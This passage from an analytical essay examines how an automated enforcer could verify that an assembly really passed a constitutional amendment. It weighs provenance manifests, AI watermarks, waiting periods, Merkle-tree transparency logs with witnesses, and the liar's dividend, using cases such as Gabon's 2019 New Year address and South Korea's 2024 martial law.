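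### What each combination should mean

The joint check is also flawed because its published rules treat any file with a valid manifest and no watermark as authenticated content, even if the manifest records that AI made the file. An enforcer should read the manifest's statements in every case.

| Manifest | AI watermark | What an enforcer should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | AI made or edited the file. Find out what it changed and ask for the original. |
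| Valid, discloses AI | Not found | The same, because the disclosure doesn't depend on the watermark. |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | The signals conflict. Set the file aside until an investigation explains why. |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Not found | The file is unchanged since signing. Its value depends on who controlled the camera and key. |
| Missing or invalid | Found | AI probably made or edited the file, but someone may have marked a genuine recording. Look for an earlier copy. |
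| Missing or invalid | Not found | Neither signal helps. Treat the file as ordinary unsigned evidence. |

When the signals conflict, the enforcer should find out which came first. Adding a watermark changes the pixels, so a file watermarked after the camera signed it no longer matches the camera's hash. If an original file from a registered camera has both a valid manifest and an AI watermark, the watermark was probably there at signing. The camera may have filmed a synthetic video on a screen, since a robust watermark can survive being refilmed. The enforcer should suspect forgery, although a false alarm from the watermark detector or AI processing inside the camera could also explain the result.

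The same conflict in a broadcaster's edited copy is less alarming, because an editor may have used AI to reduce noise without recording it in the new manifest. Comparing the copy with the camera's original would show whether the edit affected the announcement.

The enforcer should leave a disputed file out of its calculation, as it would a forged document. Otherwise, a president could block an unwelcome amendment by circulating marked copies of the session. The enforcer can still rely on the signed text, the members' confirmations and any recordings that the attacker could not have reached.

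## Waiting periods, public logs and false denials

An enforcer that finds nothing wrong with a claim can still wait before acting on it. It would publish the amendment, the roll call and the recordings it was about to accept, and give the clerk, the members and the public a fixed time to object. A forger would then have to keep the people who know most about the vote from exposing the fake until that time ran out.

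In the invented assembly, the enforcer would keep applying the term limit during the waiting period. A president whose term ended on Friday would gain nothing from a forged amendment that reached the enforcer on Thursday. But a real amendment passed that Thursday would also take effect too late, so the constitution would have to set a deadline for such votes.

### How long a wait would have been enough

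The table estimates which known fakes a waiting period would have stopped, by comparing the length of the period with the time each correction took to appear.

| Case | Time to correction | 2 hours | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's bitcoin post | 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polish mobilisation dispatches | 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remarks by Qatar's emir | Prompt denial, 4 hours to regain the site | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
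| Brazilian judge's warrant | Same day | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Myrnohrad map edit | By the next morning | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| First Paris temperature spike | 13 days until Polymarket changed stations | No | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Niger letters | About 5 months | No | No | No | No |

UMA's dispute window was two hours, which was too short in the Myrnohrad case. A one-day wait would probably have stopped five of the seven fakes, and a seven-day wait would have stopped no more. The extra days would mainly give the enforcer time to check objections. Qatar denied the emir's remarks at once, but its investigators took two weeks to announce their main findings.

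The Niger letters were not exposed sooner because the people who could show they were forged didn't have them. Once the IAEA had the letters, its staff needed only hours to do so. The waiting period should therefore begin when the enforcer has published the evidence and sent it to every member, not when the claim first arrives.

A false claim can also come true during the waiting period. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds a day after the false post, so an enforcer that waited two days would have found the approval on the SEC's website. The enforcer should treat a later genuine act as a new claim with its own date. Otherwise, the forger will have backdated the act.

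A government that had invented the vote would issue no correction, so only people outside its control could be expected to object.

### How a public log works

Those people can object to a false amendment only if they can see it. A government might show it to the enforcer alone, or publish a harmless version and change it after the waiting period. A public log that allows additions but no deletions makes both tricks harder.

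The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system for recording website certificates. It lets the owner of a website find out if an issuer has given somebody else a certificate in the site's name. The technical standard is IETF's *RFC 9162*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. If the gazette used the same design, it would work as follows:

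1. The clerk submits the amendment, and the log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt.
2. The log adds the amendment's hash to the end of its list.
3. It combines all the hashes into a single value, the root, and signs it. The signed root is called a checkpoint.
4. A reader asks for proof that the amendment is in the log, and that the log still contains everything it held before.

The method of combining the hashes, called a Merkle tree, keeps these proofs short. Suppose the log holds four notices with the hashes *h₁* to *h₄*, and *H* is the function that computes a hash. The log combines them in pairs:

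*R₄ = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))*

The log supplies *h₄* and *H(h₁, h₂)* to prove that it contains the third notice. The reader computes *h₃* from the notice, combines it with the supplied hashes to get *R₄*, and compares *R₄* with the checkpoint. In a log of about a million notices, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

The reader keeps *R₄*. When the log has grown to six notices, its new root is

*R₆ = H(R₄, H(h₅, h₆))*

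This time the log supplies *H(h₅, h₆)*, and the reader combines it with the saved *R₄*. If the result matches the new checkpoint, the first four notices are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order. If the gazette had deleted the second notice, it could not in practice find a value that, combined with *R₄*, would give the new checkpoint.

Certificate Transparency lets browsers carry on without waiting for these checks, because people expect web pages to load at once. An enforcer with a waiting period could finish every check before accepting anything.

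The receipt is useful against a government that suppresses a vote. Suppose the assembly strips the presidency of its emergency powers, and the gazette accepts the notice for its log but never adds it. A member with the signed receipt can prove that the gazette broke the log's rules. The gazette could avoid issuing a receipt by refusing the notice, so the assembly should be able to submit its acts to several logs with different operators.

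A log does not stop anyone from adding a false entry. The IETF claims only that certificate logs let interested parties detect a wrongly issued certificate. A forged amendment would get the same receipt and proofs as a real one. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide for developers, separates checks on the log's operator from checks on the entries, and warns that people often do some checks and believe they have done them all. Checking an amendment's entry means having members read it and compare it with what happened in the chamber.

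### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log. The president's staff could show the enforcer a history that includes the forged amendment and show everyone else a history without it. Each reader's proofs would pass verification because each version is internally consistent. The members would see nothing to object to, and the enforcer would treat their silence as consent.

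The operator would have to keep the two versions apart indefinitely, because every later root depends on the earlier entries. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for logs of people's public keys, calls such a fork permanent and easy to detect. But readers of the two versions must compare checkpoints to detect it, which they can't do if the government has cut their connections. A log of public keys would also help protect the members' signing keys, since a member could see if somebody had added a false key under their name.

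Outside witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an organisation that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log and, according to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, signs a new one only after verifying that it is consistent with the old one. Readers can then require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust an entry, as the specification *tlog cosignature* describes.

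The minimum has to be high enough. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, *f* of them are dishonest, and readers require *k* signatures. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting histories, while a dishonest one may sign both. Together they can produce at most *n + f* signatures, and the operator needs *2k* for two accepted histories. A split is therefore impossible if

*2k > n + f*

With ten witnesses and a minimum of seven signatures, the president would need four dishonest witnesses to split the log. But four witnesses who refused to sign could also stop every new entry, including a real amendment. Raising the minimum to nine would protect against seven dishonest witnesses, but two refusals could then block new entries.

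The enforcer and the opposition would have to rely on the same witnesses. If each had its own list, the operator could show one history to one group of witnesses and a different history to the other. At least some witnesses should be abroad, where the president can't raid their offices. Witnesses compare checkpoints without judging the entries, so they would not confirm the vote itself. The witness service may also need time to mature, since an undated transparency.dev page lists witnesses for testing and describes its production witness as still in preparation.

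### What a false denial is worth

A waiting period gives dishonest people time to object too. Someone who dislikes a genuine amendment can call the evidence for it fake and hope to benefit from the liar's dividend, which is the added plausibility that false denials gain when people know that convincing fakes exist.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured that benefit in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants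 then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The table shows the change in support compared with no response, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. In this field, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Politician's statement | Text, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
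|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed uncertainty | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Blamed opponents | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a false denial, the figure was 32 to 34 per cent. The denials worked on supporters of both the politician's party and the opposing party.

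The effect on belief was less consistent. In the fifth experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, showed no clear change. Some participants may have liked the politician better for fighting back without believing the denial.

Schiff and colleagues also compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and found no significant difference in support, so an ordinary false denial may work about as well. In another test, a fact-check removed the politician's gain, which had been only 0.08.

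The researchers measured support for politicians, not decisions about evidence, so these figures don't predict an enforcer's mistakes. They are more relevant to the public, whose objections the enforcer would invite. A roll call and a gazette notice are text, so publishing the broadcast alongside them should make a false denial harder to sustain. That advantage may have shrunk since 2022, as people have become used to realistic fake video.

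Two cases from Sudan's civil war suggest that whether a denial succeeds depends heavily on the audience. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes how supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the rival commander, was dead and that genuine videos of him were AI-made. In a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking group, 47.4 per cent of the 378 people who had seen a later video of him, also genuine, did not believe it or were unsure.

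In July 2023, a politician named Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording of himself as AI-made. This recording was also genuine, but this time the denial failed. Of 105 popular comments on his post, 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of the denial and only 1.9 per cent accepted it. Mohamed thinks people judged both cases largely by what they already believed, but warns that comments don't reliably show what people believe. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't yet imitate overlapping voices and local slang, an argument that would be much weaker against current voice generators.

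### Gabon's New Year address

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) recounts how President Zelensky answered the fake surrender video with a genuine one. In Gabon, however, a genuine video increased the confusion.

President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and spent the following months abroad. His government gave vague and sometimes conflicting accounts of his health, according to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*. On 31 December the government released his New Year address, in which he moved stiffly. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in two elections, argued that the video was a deepfake, Mother Jones (2019) reported.

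On 7 January 2019, soldiers in Gabon took over the state radio station and announced a "national restoration council". They said President Ali Bongo's video speech had "reinforced doubts" about his ability to rule, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). The coup failed within hours. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reports that later forensic analysis found no sign that the video had been manipulated, and attributes Bongo's appearance to some mixture of make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

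The soldiers may not have thought the video was fake. Their quoted words would make equal sense if they thought it was real and showed a man too ill to govern. An enforcer would have to treat the video's authenticity and Bongo's fitness for office as separate questions, because a perfect deepfake detector could have confirmed that he gave the speech without showing whether he was well enough to govern.

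The coup attempt came seven days after the address, and waiting had not settled the doubts. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* reports that the authorities censored Gabonese news sites that questioned the president's health, including one that had asked in January 2019 whether the video was a deepfake. Waiting helps only if better evidence can arrive in the meantime, such as a meeting between Bongo and independent journalists, which would probably have been more convincing than any analysis of the file.

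### Martial law in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader and later president, was in bed when his wife showed him the video. CNN's Watson, Wright and colleagues quote his reaction: "That's a deepfake. It has to be a deepfake." Lee Chang-yong, the governor of the central bank, also at first thought the address was a deepfake and that hackers had broken into the broadcaster, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Emergency Martial Law Video, I Thought It Was Deepfake*.

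The declaration was real. Neither man seems to have had anything to gain from doubting it, so this was an honest mistake and not an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend. The mistake was also reasonable, since hackers had broadcast a fake declaration of martial law in Putin's name eighteen months earlier. An enforcer that relied heavily on plausibility, or on the first reactions of well-informed people, could have rejected a genuine act.

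Lawmakers forced their way past soldiers into parliament and voted down the martial law decree within hours. If an enforcer had accepted the decree at once but waited a week to accept the vote, its robots would have enforced martial law for seven days after parliament had ended it. If it had waited a week to accept each, the robots would have enforced martial law a week late, and only for the few hours between the decree and the vote. But a week's wait would also delay the response to a real invasion. Emergency decrees therefore need a much shorter wait than amendments, and the vote that ends an emergency should never have to wait longer than the decree that began it.

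### Vague objections and floods of them

A denial takes seconds to make and may take weeks to investigate. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, discusses this imbalance at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. Dashti proposes three stages:

1. The side that offers a recording gives a basic account of where it came from and how people have handled it since.
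2. The side that objects gives a specific reason to doubt this particular recording. "Videos can be deepfaked" is not enough.
3. If the reason is specific, the judges investigate as far as the recording's importance justifies.

The objector doesn't have to prove that the recording is fake. A failed objection doesn't prove that the recording is genuine, so the judges may still give it little weight. The proposal is untested, and a criminal court has more time and more powers than an enforcer would, but an enforcer could easily adopt the second stage. An objection such as "The roll call lists me as voting yes, and I voted no" is specific, and the enforcer can check that the member signed it. An opponent might also submit an AI-marked copy of a genuine recording, as in a reversal attack. That objection would be specific enough to investigate, but comparing the copy with the original should defeat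 it.

Dashti adds that a court shouldn't reject an objection as vague if the other side holds the files needed to make it precise. An enforcer should therefore publish the complete recordings and records, not just its conclusion.

Requiring objectors to give specific reasons doesn't prevent flooding, because a language model can write thousands of specific objections. If each took two hours to check, 10,000 would take 20,000 hours. If only registered members could object, once each, the 150 members could create at most 300 hours of work, which six people could finish in seven eight-hour days. The enforcer could let the public send evidence to members, who would decide what to submit.

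Operators of public logs have a similar problem. Sigsum, a log for digital signatures, aims to be open to everyone but uses the domain-name system to limit spam. This would deter a prankster more than a government, which could register thousands of domain names. A fixed list of members is safer, as long as those members can reach the enforcer.

No objection should extend the wait automatically. Otherwise one member could keep the old rule in force by filing a new complaint every week.

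### Seven days with a free assembly

Suppose the enforcer receives a claim that the invented assembly has abolished the term limit by 100 votes to 50, and the clerk, the gazette and the broadcaster all support it. If there is a 2 per cent chance that one attacker controls all three, their agreement raises the probability that the amendment passed from 1 to about 30 per cent. The enforcer publishes the evidence, sends it to all 150 members and waits seven days.

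If the real vote was 90 to 60, the published roll call will list at least ten members as voting yes when they voted no. They are free to travel, call reporters and send signed statements, and the other members who voted no can support them, so the claim would probably be discredited on the first day.

If the amendment did pass, some of the 50 opponents may still call the records fake. But the roll call lists their votes correctly, and none of the 100 supporters disputes it. The enforcer investigates the opponents' reasons and finds nothing to support them, so the week ends without a valid objection.

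How much this silence is worth depends on a likelihood ratio:

*P(no valid objection | amendment passed) / P(no valid objection | amendment did not pass)*

Suppose that a free assembly would fail to produce a valid objection to a false claim 1 per cent of the time, and that there would be no apparently valid objection after a genuine vote 90 per cent of the time. The absence of such an objection is then 90 times as likely after a genuine vote as after a false claim, so a week without one raises the probability that the amendment passed from 30 to 97.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the probability would also rise for any other assembly whose members could speak freely.

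### Seven days with the members detained

Now suppose soldiers detain the members on the evening of the supposed vote, and the government cuts off the internet. Both steps are plausible. Korea JoongAng Daily (2024) reported that a list drawn up around the time of South Korea's martial law included Lee and the speaker of the National Assembly. Credendo's *Gabon* reports that the country temporarily lost internet access during the coup attempt.

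The enforcer publishes the same evidence and again receives no response for seven days. This time the members would have stayed silent whether or not the vote was real. If the chance of silence is 99 per cent after a real vote and 95 per cent after an invented one, the ratio of the two is only 1.04, and the probability that the vote was real rises from 30 to 31 per cent.

Even 31 per cent is too high, because a president who has locked up the assembly probably also controls the clerk, the gazette and the broadcaster. Their agreement should therefore leave the probability below 2 per cent, and the week of silence barely changes it.

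The enforcer may not know whether the members are free. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that, if the claim is false, the president has silenced them all. The chance of silence after a false claim is then

*0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.104*

The ratio falls from 90 to about 8.7, and a quiet week raises the probability from 30 per cent to only 79 per cent. A small doubt about whether the members are free therefore makes their silence much weaker evidence.

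So the enforcer has to test whether the members can speak before it treats their silence as evidence. It could ask each member for a signed reply every day, even one that only acknowledges the message. Soldiers could force a member to sign, so foreign observers or reporters should also meet some members in person.

If too many members disappear, the enforcer should pause the waiting period for any amendment that extends the president's power. The term limit then stays in force, and the president gains nothing by holding the members for longer than a week. The enforcer shouldn't pause the period because of missing replies alone, since the 50 opponents could then hold up a genuine amendment by refusing to answer. Observers could look for those opponents, and would find them at home and free to talk.

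Stopping the clock would have the opposite effect if the assembly had voted to take away the emergency powers, because the president could keep them by arresting everyone who had voted. For such an amendment, the clock should keep running, and the enforcer should accept the vote if it received signed confirmations from 100 members before the arrests.
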